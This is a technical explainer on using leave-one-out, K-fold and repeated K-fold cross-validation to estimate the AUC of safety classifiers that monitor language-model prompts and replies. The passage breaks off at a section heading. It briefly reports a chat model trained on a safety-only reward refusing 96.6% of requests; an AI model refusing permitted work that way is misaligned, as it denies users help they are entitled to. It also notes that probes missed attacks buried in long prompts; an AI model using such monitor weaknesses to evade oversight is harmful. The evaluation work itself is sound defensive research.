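# Leave-one-out, K-fold and repeated K-fold cross-validation for estimating the AUC of harmful-content classifiers

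## Safety filters, the AUC and the need for held-out data

A safety filter is a classifier that scores prompts to a language model, or the model's replies, for harm and blocks those above a threshold. Developers often summarise its quality by the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, counting ties as half. When they have only a few hundred labelled examples, they tend to estimate the AUC by cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on part of the data and scoring the part left out. Leave-one-out, K-fold and repeated K-fold are the common versions, and they can give different AUCs for the same kind of filter on the same data.

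### What the classifiers take in and put out

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety filters, defines a filter as a function that takes a prompt, a reply or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". If the filter blocks, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the reply. The filter usually decides by comparing a number, the score, with a threshold.

The method of scoring that takes the least computation is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations. Activations are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one multiplies each token's activations by learned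 weights, averages over the tokens, adds a constant and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. This probe missed 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, so the team built probes that combine the tokens in other ways. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines a linear probe with a larger classifier. The probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is still writing its reply. If that score exceeds a first threshold, the larger classifier, a fine-tuned language model, also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of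 exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, generates its verdict as text. It labels a prompt or reply safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm. For a reply, it also states whether the reply is a refusal, so it doubles as a refusal detector, a classifier that decides whether a model's reply declines the request. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) shows why developers want one. When the team trained a small chat model with a reward for safety alone, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also penalised refusals and favoured helpful answers, the rate was 5.3%. On two benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard found more than 98% of refusals, and between 83% and 91% of the replies it marked as refusals were refusals. Everything below about harmful and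 benign examples also applies to refusal detectors, with refusals in place of harmful examples.

### Thresholds, error rates and the ROC curve

Any threshold determines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of harmful examples that score above the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign examples that score above it. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

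On a finite dataset, both rates move in steps because they change only when the threshold passes an actual score. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines a public implementation that wrongly interpolated between steps when the requested threshold was not among the stored ones. For one simple classifier, the implementation reported a false positive rate of 50.0%, but direct counting gives 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

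The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. For example, three harmful prompts might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four benign ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Harmful blocked | Benign blocked | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
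| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives 19/24, or about 0.79. That area is the AUC (many papers write AUROC). There is a second way to reach it, without drawing anything. Write $s_i$ for the $n_1$ harmful scores and $t_j$ for the $n_0$ benign ones. Then, in the form that Yousef (2019), in *A Leisurely Look at Versions and Variants of the Cross Validation Estimator*, takes from the Mann–Whitney rank test,

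$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\psi(s_i,t_j),$$

where $\psi$ is 1 if the harmful score is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The prompt at 0.9 beats all four benign ones and earns 4 points. The prompt at 0.6 loses to 0.7 and beats the rest, for 3. The prompt at 0.4 loses to 0.7, ties with 0.4 and beats the other two, for 2.5. The total is 9.5, and 9.5/12 is again 0.79. A filter that scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that puts every harmful example above every benign one has an AUC of 1.

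This sum depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.2 to all seven would leave the AUC at 0.79, although a filter with a fixed threshold would block more. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to block 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated release and changed nothing else. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 cases, while the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

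### What the AUC leaves out near a 1% false positive rate

Nearly all real traffic is benign, so a filter has to run at the far left of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is low. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 prompts include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 benign ones, and a false positive rate of 1% blocks 999 of the benign prompts. Even if the filter catches every harmful prompt, about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning's Razor* that the workable false positive rate for such classifiers is often below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold, they weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

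The AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, including those like 30% or 60% at which nobody would run a filter. Two filters with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at a usable false positive rate. For example, filter A might score 90% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt and the other 10% below every benign prompt. Filter B might score 10% of benign prompts above every harmful prompt and the other 90% below every harmful prompt. Both filters score the harmful prompt higher in 90% of harmful-benign pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.90. At a 1% false positive rate, filter A catches 90% of harmful prompts, while filter B catches none because the top 10% of its benign scores are above every harmful score.

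Real filters show milder versions of this. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared probes on Llama-3.1-8B with different short instructions appended to the user's prompt. One instruction was to classify the input as malicious or benign, the other to classify it as A or B. Averaged over nine datasets of attacks, the AUCs were 0.936 and 0.934, but at a 1% false positive rate the first probe caught about 50% of attacks and the second about 22%. On HarmBench, one of the nine, they caught 44.8% and 4.5%, with AUCs of 0.911 and 0.900. David and Fomin are cautious about the size of the gap because a single point on the curve is noisy, but the first probe was ahead on all nine datasets.

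A classifier with a good AUC can also miss most harmful prompts when its false positive rate is kept low. Before any update, Shire and Kim's probes had AUCs of about 0.92 on one dataset but caught only around 40% of harmful prompts with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned classifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 15.3% of benign ones. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 13.8% of harmful examples, compared with 40.0% for the same classifier without the reasoning. The reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the classifier was wrong, so no threshold could separate its confident errors from its correct detections.

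Developers with small datasets report the AUC because the alternative, the detection rate at a low false positive rate, is very noisy. To aim for a 1% false positive rate, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of a set of benign prompts exceed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, do this with 200 benign prompts in one of their settings, so only two prompts can score above the threshold, which sits just below the second-highest benign score. Without one of those two prompts, the threshold would have dropped to the next score down, and the detection rate could have jumped. If a filter blocks two of 200 benign prompts at a threshold fixed beforehand, the usual 95% binomial interval for its true false positive rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Shire and Kim had 1,000 benign prompts in the first part of their study, which put the threshold near the tenth-highest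 score. They still found that the result depended on which prompts fell in the calibration set, so they redrew the set 1,000 times and averaged the results.

The AUC, by contrast, uses every example. With 100 harmful and 200 benign prompts, it averages 20,000 comparisons, and although these overlap heavily, no two prompts can change the result much. As a compromise, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic axis. This also requires many benign prompts. With 200, the smallest rate above zero is 0.5%, so there are no observations between 0.1% and 0.5%. In most projects benign prompts are far easier to collect than harmful ones, and a developer who needs a credible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate should gather thousands of them, as Shire and Kim did in the second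 part of their study. With only a few hundred examples, the AUC is a fair measure of how well a filter ranks prompts, and the detection rate at 1% is worth reporting with it, along with the number of benign prompts used to set the threshold.

### Filters that output only a label

Some filters give no score, just "harmful" or "not harmful". Treat the answers as scores of 1 and 0, and the AUC still exists. A random pair counts as a full win when the filter flags the harmful example and passes the benign one. It counts as half when the filter gives both the same label. Write TNR for the true negative rate, the share of benign examples that pass (1 − FPR). Then

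$$\mathrm{AUC}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{TNR}+\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TNR})+(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,\mathrm{TNR}\big]=\tfrac12(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}).$$

The AUC of a yes-or-no filter is the mean of its true positive and true negative rates, also known as balanced accuracy. It describes only one fixed operating point. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested several versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of filters, and found that they passed 97% to 99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones. Their AUCs as yes-or-no filters are therefore between 0.51 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

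A score can often be recovered from a filter built from a language model, because the model produces its label one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first token, "safe" or "unsafe", as the score, and Chegini and colleagues do much the same. They also had the model state its confidence in words, but this did far worse and detected nothing on several datasets at a 1% false positive rate.

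Qwen3Guard's three labels fall in between and allow two thresholds, a strict one that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose one that counts it as safe. Its developers report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged examples that are harmful), rather than the AUC. For the largest version, switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat benchmark but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis benchmark. Much of the difference comes from how broadly each benchmark defines harmful content.

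### Why scores on training data flatter a classifier

Suppose a developer trains a linear probe on 300 labelled prompts and then computes the AUC on the same 300. If each prompt's activations contain 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values, and barring coincidences among the activations, some setting of those values will separate the 300 prompts into any two groups. Even if the developer assigned the labels by coin toss, the probe could reach a training AUC of 1.0, but its AUC on new prompts would be 0.5, no better than chance. Penalising large weights (regularisation) weakens this effect but does not remove it. A classifier always fits some accidents of its training sample that do not recur in new data.

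A reliable estimate therefore needs examples that played no part in training. Kramár and colleagues keep three sets with no prompt in common: a training set, a validation set for choosing the threshold and the best of 100 training runs, and a test set for the reported result. The validation and test sets must be separate because choosing is a weak form of training. The best of 100 runs won partly by luck, which inflates its score on the validation set. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) whose work was not in the training data. When they combined the probe with a second classifier, however, they picked the weighting that did best on the test exchanges. With one adjustable number and 7,000 exchanges, this probably inflated the result only slightly, especially since equal weights did nearly as well, but with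 70 exchanges the inflation would no longer be slight.

When a developer has only 300 labeled examples, holding back 100 for testing leaves a third fewer for training, and the AUC estimate rests on just those 100. Cross-validation instead uses every example for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles the 300 examples, splits them into five parts of 60, trains on four parts, scores the fifth, and repeats until every part has been scored. Each example's score then comes from a classifier trained without it. The scores come from five slightly different classifiers, and the developer usually deploys a sixth, trained on all 300 examples, so it is not obvious which classifier's performance the AUC describes. Yousef compares the many versions of cross-validation in the literature and recommends keeping three: leave-one-out, K-fold and repeated K-fold.

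All of these methods assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that knowing one example gives no information about which others are in the dataset. Identically distributed examples all come from one fixed population. For the estimate to apply to deployment, that population must also be the one the filter will face. Under these conditions, a held-out prompt can stand in for a future prompt. Twenty prompts built from one jailbreak template are not independent, and prompts from a red-team campaign that looks nothing like ordinary traffic do not come from the same population as that traffic.

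### When cross-validation is needed and when a test set will do

Cross-validation is worthwhile when a developer builds a classifier from scarce labels and has no second dataset to test it on. The typical case is a probe or a fine-tuned filter trained on a few hundred examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) study an extreme version, with one to ten positive examples against hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Their main experiments use no validation set, reasoning that a developer with so few positive examples could not spare any. They could still measure the AUC on a separate test set because they simulated the shortage using large public datasets. A team with only ten real positive examples has no such test set, so it can estimate the AUC only by holding out different examples in turn and training on the rest.

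There is less reason to use cross-validation when thousands of labels are available. Shire and Kim trained on 3,200 prompts at a time and kept thousands more for calibration and testing. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million training samples and tested on public benchmarks. Projects of that size sometimes still use cross-validation for an internal choice. Tehabsim and colleagues had 1,600 labelled prompts for their linear probe and used five-fold cross-validation to choose which layer of the language model to read. They then retrained the probe on all 1,600 prompts and tested it on attacks that they had not used to choose the layer.

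Scoring an existing filter does not require cross-validation, because nothing is trained and every labelled example is already a test example. Young ran ten published filters once each on 1,445 prompts and computed an ordinary confidence interval for each result. The best, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of prompts (95% interval 83.4% to 87.1%). Such a score can still mislead if the filter's makers trained it on the same public prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 that Young had newly written. Young suspects contamination, but many of the new prompts also used a different style of attack, such as presenting a harmful request as corporate work, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Cross-validation could not have helped, because any overlap arose before Young's test began.

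The exemption no longer applies once the tester adjusts the filter. Choosing a threshold on the test prompts, or rewording a language-model filter's instructions until its results improve, is a small-scale form of training. The final figure then has to come from prompts that were not used for these adjustments.

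## How each method computes an AUC

Each cross-validation method estimates the AUC by comparing a harmful example's score with a benign example's score for many pairs, then averaging the results. The methods differ in which pairs they compare and in what data the classifier trained on before scoring them. The example below uses 40 harmful and 60 benign prompts, which form 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs.

### The pair comparison

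The harmful examples are $x_1,\dots,x_{n_1}$, the benign ones are $z_1,\dots,z_{n_0}$, and $D$ is the whole dataset. The classifier trained on a set $T$ is $h_T$, and $h_T(x)$ is its score for example $x$, with a higher score meaning more harmful. The comparison function, or kernel, is $\psi(s,t)$ from the AUC formula above. The harmful example's score always comes first, so $\psi$ equals 1 when the harmful example scores higher.

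Published formulas differ in which class they expect to score higher. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (Yousef, 2019; May 2022 revision, earlier titled *A Leisurely Look*) sets the kernel to 1 when the first score is lower, so harmful examples have to be class 2. Yousef's companion paper, *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance* (2019), sets it to 1 when the first score is higher, so harmful examples have to be class 1. Using the kernel from one paper with the class labels from the other gives one minus the AUC, for example 0.21 instead of 0.79.

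The symbol $h_T$ covers the whole training procedure, so a developer who uses the labelled prompts to rescale the activations, pick a layer or set the strength of regularisation has to redo those steps for every $T$. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a medical pilot study, repeats only some of its steps. For each held-out pair of patients, it refits the scaling of two markers on the remaining patients but keeps the markers' 85:15 weighting fixed. The same patients had already influenced that weighting, so holding them out does not remove their influence.

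### Why leave-one-out has to leave out two

To estimate an error rate with leave-one-out, the developer sets one example aside, trains on the rest, checks whether the classifier classifies that example correctly, and repeats this for every example. This doesn't work directly for an AUC, which compares the scores of examples from both classes. If the developer sets aside a harmful prompt and trains on the other 99, the classifier gives that prompt a score, but there is no held-out benign score to compare it with, because all 60 benign prompts were in the training set.

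One solution is to borrow the benign score from another fit. This is pooled leave-one-out, which Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, write in essentially this form:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{LOO}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\psi\big(h_{D\setminus\{x_i\}}(x_i),\;h_{D\setminus\{z_j\}}(z_j)\big).$$

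Leave-one-out takes 100 fits and covers all 2,400 pairs. But the two scores in each pair come from different classifiers, each of which had the other prompt in its training set. The two classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale, which can bias the estimate.

The alternative is to hold out both members of the pair and score them with the same classifier:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{LPO}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\psi\big(h_{D\setminus\{x_i,z_j\}}(x_i),\;h_{D\setminus\{x_i,z_j\}}(z_j)\big).$$

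This is leave-pair-out, which Yousef calls leave-one-out when the measure is an AUC. *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* recommends it for small datasets because it is almost unbiased. In the example it takes 2,400 fits, each on 39 harmful and 59 benign prompts, and each fit gives one comparison, scored 0, ½ or 1. That is feasible for a linear probe, since the developer computes the activations once and each fit is then quick. Most teams could not fine-tune a language model 2,400 times.

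Leave-pair-out gives an AUC but no ROC curve. Each harmful prompt ends up with 60 scores, one for every benign partner, and each benign prompt with 40, so there is no single ranking along which to move a threshold. Montoya Perez and colleagues get a ranking by running a tournament. They hold out every possible pair, including pairs from the same class, and count how many other examples each example beats:

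$$S(i)=\sum_{j\neq i}H\big(h_{D\setminus\{i,j\}}(i)-h_{D\setminus\{i,j\}}(j)\big),$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over all examples of either class and $H$ is 1 for a positive difference, ½ for zero and 0 for a negative one. The win counts then serve as scores for an ordinary ROC curve. With 100 prompts there are 4,950 pairs and as many fits. The tournament can contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each of the three matches uses a slightly different classifier. Many cycles are a sign that the learning method is unstable on the data. A developer still cannot read a deployment threshold off the curve, since its horizontal and vertical positions correspond to numbers of wins, and the deployed filter outputs scores.

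### Paired and within-fold K-fold

K-fold cross-validation holds out one fold at a time. For an AUC, it is best to stratify the folds, which means dividing each class separately so that every fold contains both. With K = 5, each fold contains 8 of the 40 harmful prompts and 12 of the 60 benign ones. If a developer shuffles the classes together instead, some folds may contain no harmful prompts, and those folds have no AUC. If only five of 100 prompts are harmful, a given fold of 20 has a 32% chance of containing none. Even with stratification, as Montoya Perez and colleagues point out, the size of the smaller class limits K, so a developer with ten harmful examples can use at most ten folds.

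In paired K-fold, the developer holds out one harmful fold $k$ and one benign fold $l$, trains on the other 32 harmful and 48 benign prompts, and compares the 8 × 12 = 96 held-out pairs. Doing this for all 25 combinations of folds covers 25 × 96 = 2,400 pairs, each exactly once. Write $h_{kl}$ for the classifier trained without harmful fold $k$ and benign fold $l$, and let $k(i)$ and $l(j)$ be the folds that contain $x_i$ and $z_j$. Then

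$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{paired}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\psi\big(h_{k(i)\,l(j)}(x_i),\;h_{k(i)\,l(j)}(z_j)\big).$$

The two classes can have different numbers of folds. If each of 40 harmful prompts and 60 benign prompts has its own fold, the formula becomes the one for leave-pair-out cross-validation.

Within-fold K-fold is the cheaper and more familiar procedure. It holds out harmful fold 1 with benign fold 1, then 2 with 2, and so on, and averages the K results:

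$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{within}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_1m_0}\sum_{x_i\in\text{fold }k}\;\sum_{z_j\in\text{fold }k}\psi\big(h_{kk}(x_i),\;h_{kk}(z_j)\big),$$

where $m_1=n_1/K$ and $m_0=n_0/K$ are the numbers of harmful and benign examples in a fold. It takes 5 fits and compares 5 × 96 = 480 pairs. Yousef calls this the "reduced" variant, having met it in practice and in conversations with practitioners, and notes that it saves computation at the price of a more variable estimate.

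The 25 combinations form a grid, with the harmful folds as rows and the benign folds as columns. Within-fold K-fold uses the five cells on the diagonal. However, the numbering of the benign folds is arbitrary. Adding one to each number, with 5 becoming 1, puts five other cells on the diagonal and generally gives a different AUC from the same folds. The five possible rotations, including the original numbering, together use every cell once, and the average of their AUCs is exactly the paired K-fold AUC.

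Adding folds makes the training sets larger but reduces the number of pairs compared in the within-fold version. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives that number as $n_1n_0/K$. Ten folds compare 240 of the 2,400 pairs, and 20 folds compare 120. Error rates involve no such trade-off, because K-fold tests every example once whatever K is. Paired K-fold also avoids the trade-off but needs K² fits, which is 100 for ten folds and 400 for 20.

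The word "pooled" has two meanings in this literature. In Montoya Perez and colleagues' paper, pooled K-fold collects the scores from all the test folds and computes one AUC from them. With five folds, this covers all 2,400 pairs and needs only 5 fits, but in 1,920 of those pairs the two scores come from different classifiers, as in pooled leave-one-out. In Yousef's paper, the pooled variant is the paired formula above, in which both scores always come from the same classifier, and "pooled" refers only to the order of summation.

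### Repeated K-fold

A single K-fold run depends on how the shuffle happened to assign the prompts to folds. Repeated K-fold does the whole procedure $R$ times with fresh shuffles and averages the results. For the paired version, let $h^{(r)}_{ij}$ be the classifier that repetition $r$ trained without the folds containing $x_i$ and $z_j$. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{rep}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\left[\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\psi\big(h^{(r)}_{ij}(x_i),\;h^{(r)}_{ij}(z_j)\big)\right].$$

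The bracketed term is the average result for one pair over $R$ different training sets. Yousef writes the sum in this order because it makes the estimator smooth, and one way of calculating a standard error requires a smooth estimator.

Developers can also repeat the within-fold version. Twenty repetitions with K = 5 take 100 fits and make 20 × 480 = 9,600 comparisons, an average of four per pair. A given harmful prompt and benign prompt share a fold in one repetition out of five on average, so the chance that they never share one in 20 repetitions is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. About 28 of the 2,400 pairs are therefore never compared, while others are compared eight times or more.

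### Averaging over pairs or over folds

Some implementations compute an AUC for each fold and then average the AUCs. Others add up all the pair comparisons and divide once at the end. Yousef proves that for K-fold the two give the same number. Take paired K-fold. The fold-first version averages $m_1m_0$ comparisons in each of K² cells and then averages the cells, so every comparison has weight

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m_1m_0}=\frac{1}{(Km_1)(Km_0)}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0},$$

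which is its weight in the pair-first version. Each pair belongs to exactly one cell, so the two sums contain the same terms. Repeated K-fold follows at once: the equality holds within each repetition, and the order in which one adds the repetitions makes no difference.

The same arithmetic applies to a single within-fold run. Suppose each of the five folds has 96 comparisons, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 88, 84, 90, 80 and 86 of them, with no ties. The mean of the five AUCs is 0.892, the same as the proportion across all the comparisons, 428/480.

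The proof assumes folds of equal size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an extreme example for accuracy, with one fold of 10 examples and another of 90. The classifier is right on 90% of the first and 80% of the second, so the average over folds is 85%, but its accuracy over all 100 examples is 81%. Ordinary software makes folds that differ by at most one example in each class, so the discrepancy is small unless the folds contain only a few harmful examples.

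The equality also fails for repeated within-fold K-fold. Averaging over the 20 runs gives a pair that shared a fold in eight runs eight times as much weight as a pair that shared a fold in only one. Averaging each pair's results first gives the two pairs equal weight. The two averages generally differ when the number of repetitions is finite, so a developer who repeats the within-fold version should state which one they report. The usual choice is the average over runs.

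### Monte Carlo cross-validation

In Monte Carlo cross-validation, the developer draws a random test set, trains on everything else, scores the test set, and repeats with a new draw. In the example, a run might hold out 8 harmful and 12 benign prompts, as one cell of paired K-fold does. Test sets from different runs can overlap, so some prompts appear in many test sets and others in few.

Let $I_i^m$ be 1 if run $m$ holds out harmful example $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $J_j^m$ do the same for benign example $j$, and let $\psi_{ij}^m$ be the result of their comparison in that run. Averaging for each pair first gives

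$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}_{\mathrm{MC}}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\frac{\sum_m I_i^mJ_j^m\,\psi_{ij}^m}{\sum_m I_i^mJ_j^m}.$$

The version that averages over runs first multiplies each pair's fraction by a weight,

$$w_{ij}=\frac{K^2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}I_i^mJ_j^m,$$

where $M$ is the number of runs. A pair that came up more often than expected has a weight above 1, which is why Yousef finds the two versions unequal for any finite $M$. A run holds out a given pair with probability 1/K², so by the law of large numbers every weight tends to 1 as $M$ grows, and the difference disappears.

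Repeated paired K-fold also converges to the common limit. It tests each pair once per repetition, using a classifier trained on a random 32 of the other harmful prompts and 48 of the other benign ones. Over many repetitions, the pair's average result converges to its expected value over all such training sets. Monte Carlo tests the pair only in a random subset of its runs, but it draws the training sets in the same way, so the pair's average has the same limit.

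Monte Carlo takes longer to converge, which Yousef attributes to the many runs that do not test a given pair (24 of every 25 in the example). Comparing the methods by number of runs puts Monte Carlo at a disadvantage, because one of its runs takes a single fit, while one repetition of paired five-fold takes 25. Per fit, both methods test each pair equally often on average, but Monte Carlo spreads the tests less evenly. After 100 runs, the average pair has been tested four times, but about 40 pairs have not been tested at all, and the pair-first formula is undefined until every pair has been tested at least once. O'Connell and Speiser show that this unevenness adds variance, which K-fold avoids by testing every example equally often. Monte Carlo's one practical advantage is that the developer can choose the size of the test set and the number of runs independently.

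### The leave-one-out bootstrap

The bootstrap draws its training sets with replacement. The developer draws 40 times from the 40 harmful prompts, putting each prompt back before the next draw, and then draws 60 times from the benign prompts in the same way. Some prompts appear in the resample more than once and others not at all. The classifier trains on the resample, including the duplicates, and scores the prompts that are missing from it.

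For an error rate, the leave-one-out bootstrap averages each example's errors over the resamples that omit it, then averages over examples. The AUC version is the leave-pair-out bootstrap, which *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) describes as averaging each pair's comparison over many resamples and trainings. It uses the Monte Carlo formula, but $I_i^m$ and $J_j^m$ now equal 1 when resample $m$ omits example $i$ or $j$, respectively. In the worked example, a resample omits about 36% of the prompts in each class and so tests a given pair about 13% of the time.

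Despite the similar formula, this estimator is distinct from repeated K-fold and does not converge to it. A resample contains about 64 different prompts on average, compared with 80 in five-fold cross-validation, so its classifiers usually perform worse. Yousef also derives a lower share of distinct examples, about half, by treating every possible collection of prompts as equally likely. Ordinary bootstrap software draws one prompt at a time, which does not make the collections equally likely, so the usual figure of about 63% applies.

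The order of averaging matters here too. The number of omitted prompts varies between resamples, so weighting every resample equally gives some pairs more weight than others. Yousef concludes that this version and the one that weights every pair equally stay different however many resamples the developer draws, but *Machine Learning Assessment* reports very similar results from both in practice.

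### Yousef's advice to keep three methods

These results are the basis of Yousef's advice to keep only leave-one-out, K-fold and repeated K-fold, and to drop Monte Carlo because repeated K-fold reaches the same answer sooner. The advice is still in the paper's listed abstract but no longer in the text of the 2022 revision. In the revision, Yousef treats both Monte Carlo and repeated K-fold as candidates for a better standard error, and says final advice must wait for that method and for a large comparative study. The revision still contains the proofs of redundancy, which are reason enough to prefer repeated K-fold to Monte Carlo when both are available.

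For an AUC, the three methods on the list are leave-pair-out, paired K-fold and repeated paired K-fold. The advice does not cover pooled leave-one-out or within-fold K-fold. The table shows how much computation each method needs for the 40 harmful and 60 benign prompts, with five folds unless the row states otherwise.

| Method | Fits | Comparisons | Different pairs compared | Training prompts per fit |
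|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-fold K-fold | 5 | 480 | 480 | 80 |
| Pooled K-fold | 5 | 2,400 (1,920 across classifiers) | 2,400 | 80 |
| Paired K-fold | 25 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 80 |
| Pooled leave-one-out | 100 | 2,400 (all across classifiers) | 2,400 | 99 |
| Within-fold K-fold, 20 repetitions | 100 | 9,600 | about 2,372 | 80 |
| Paired K-fold, 4 repetitions | 100 | 9,600 | 2,400 | 80 |
| Monte Carlo, 100 runs | 100 | 9,600 | about 2,360 | 80 |
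| Paired K-fold, ten folds | 100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 90 |
| Leave-pair-out | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 98 |

Twenty within-fold repetitions and four paired ones both take 100 fits and make the same number of comparisons, but only the paired runs compare every pair exactly four times. A developer who can run 100 fits therefore has no computational reason to restrict comparisons to pairs that share a fold. With only five or ten fits, within-fold K-fold is the only version in the table that always compares scores from the same classifier.

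### What common software computes

The standard function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, is *cross_val_score*. For a classifier with two classes, it makes five stratified folds by default (three before version 0.22) and returns one score per fold. The score is the classifier's default measure, normally accuracy, unless the developer chooses another, as the examples in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide illustrate. If the developer chooses the AUC, the mean of the five scores is the within-fold K-fold AUC, based on 480 of the 2,400 pairs. The function does not shuffle the data, so rerunning it uses the same folds and doesn't show how much the AUC depends on the split.

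A second function, scikit-learn's *cross_val_predict*, returns one held-out prediction per example. Computing a single AUC from all of these predictions gives pooled K-fold or, with one example per fold, pooled leave-one-out. People who want leave-one-out tend to use this function because the first cannot compute an AUC from a single held-out prompt. The documentation warns that scoring the predictions together may not be a valid measure of performance. In a discussion on the library's mailing list, *Why is cross_val_predict discouraged?* (2019), one reply calls an AUC computed this way "almost meaningless" when the scores have different calibrations across splits. The function returns predicted labels by default, so unless the developer requests probabilities or decision scores, the AUC is just the balanced accuracy of a yes-or-no filter.

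Neither function has paired K-fold or leave-pair-out built in, but the first accepts any list of training and test sets. For paired five-fold, the developer supplies 25 splits, each of which tests on one harmful fold and one benign fold and trains on the rest. If the folds are equal in size, the mean of the 25 AUCs is the paired K-fold AUC. Leave-pair-out works the same way, with 2,400 splits that each test on one harmful prompt and one benign prompt. The second function can't do either because it requires each example to be in exactly one test set, and paired five-fold puts every prompt in five test sets.

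## Why pooled leave-one-out can understate the AUC

In pooled leave-one-out, the classifier that scores a harmful prompt has trained on one fewer harmful example than the classifier that scores a benign prompt. Classifiers trained on fewer harmful examples tend to give all prompts lower scores. Harmful prompts therefore score slightly too low relative to benign ones, and the pooled AUC tends to be too low.

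### A classifier that learns only the share of harmful examples

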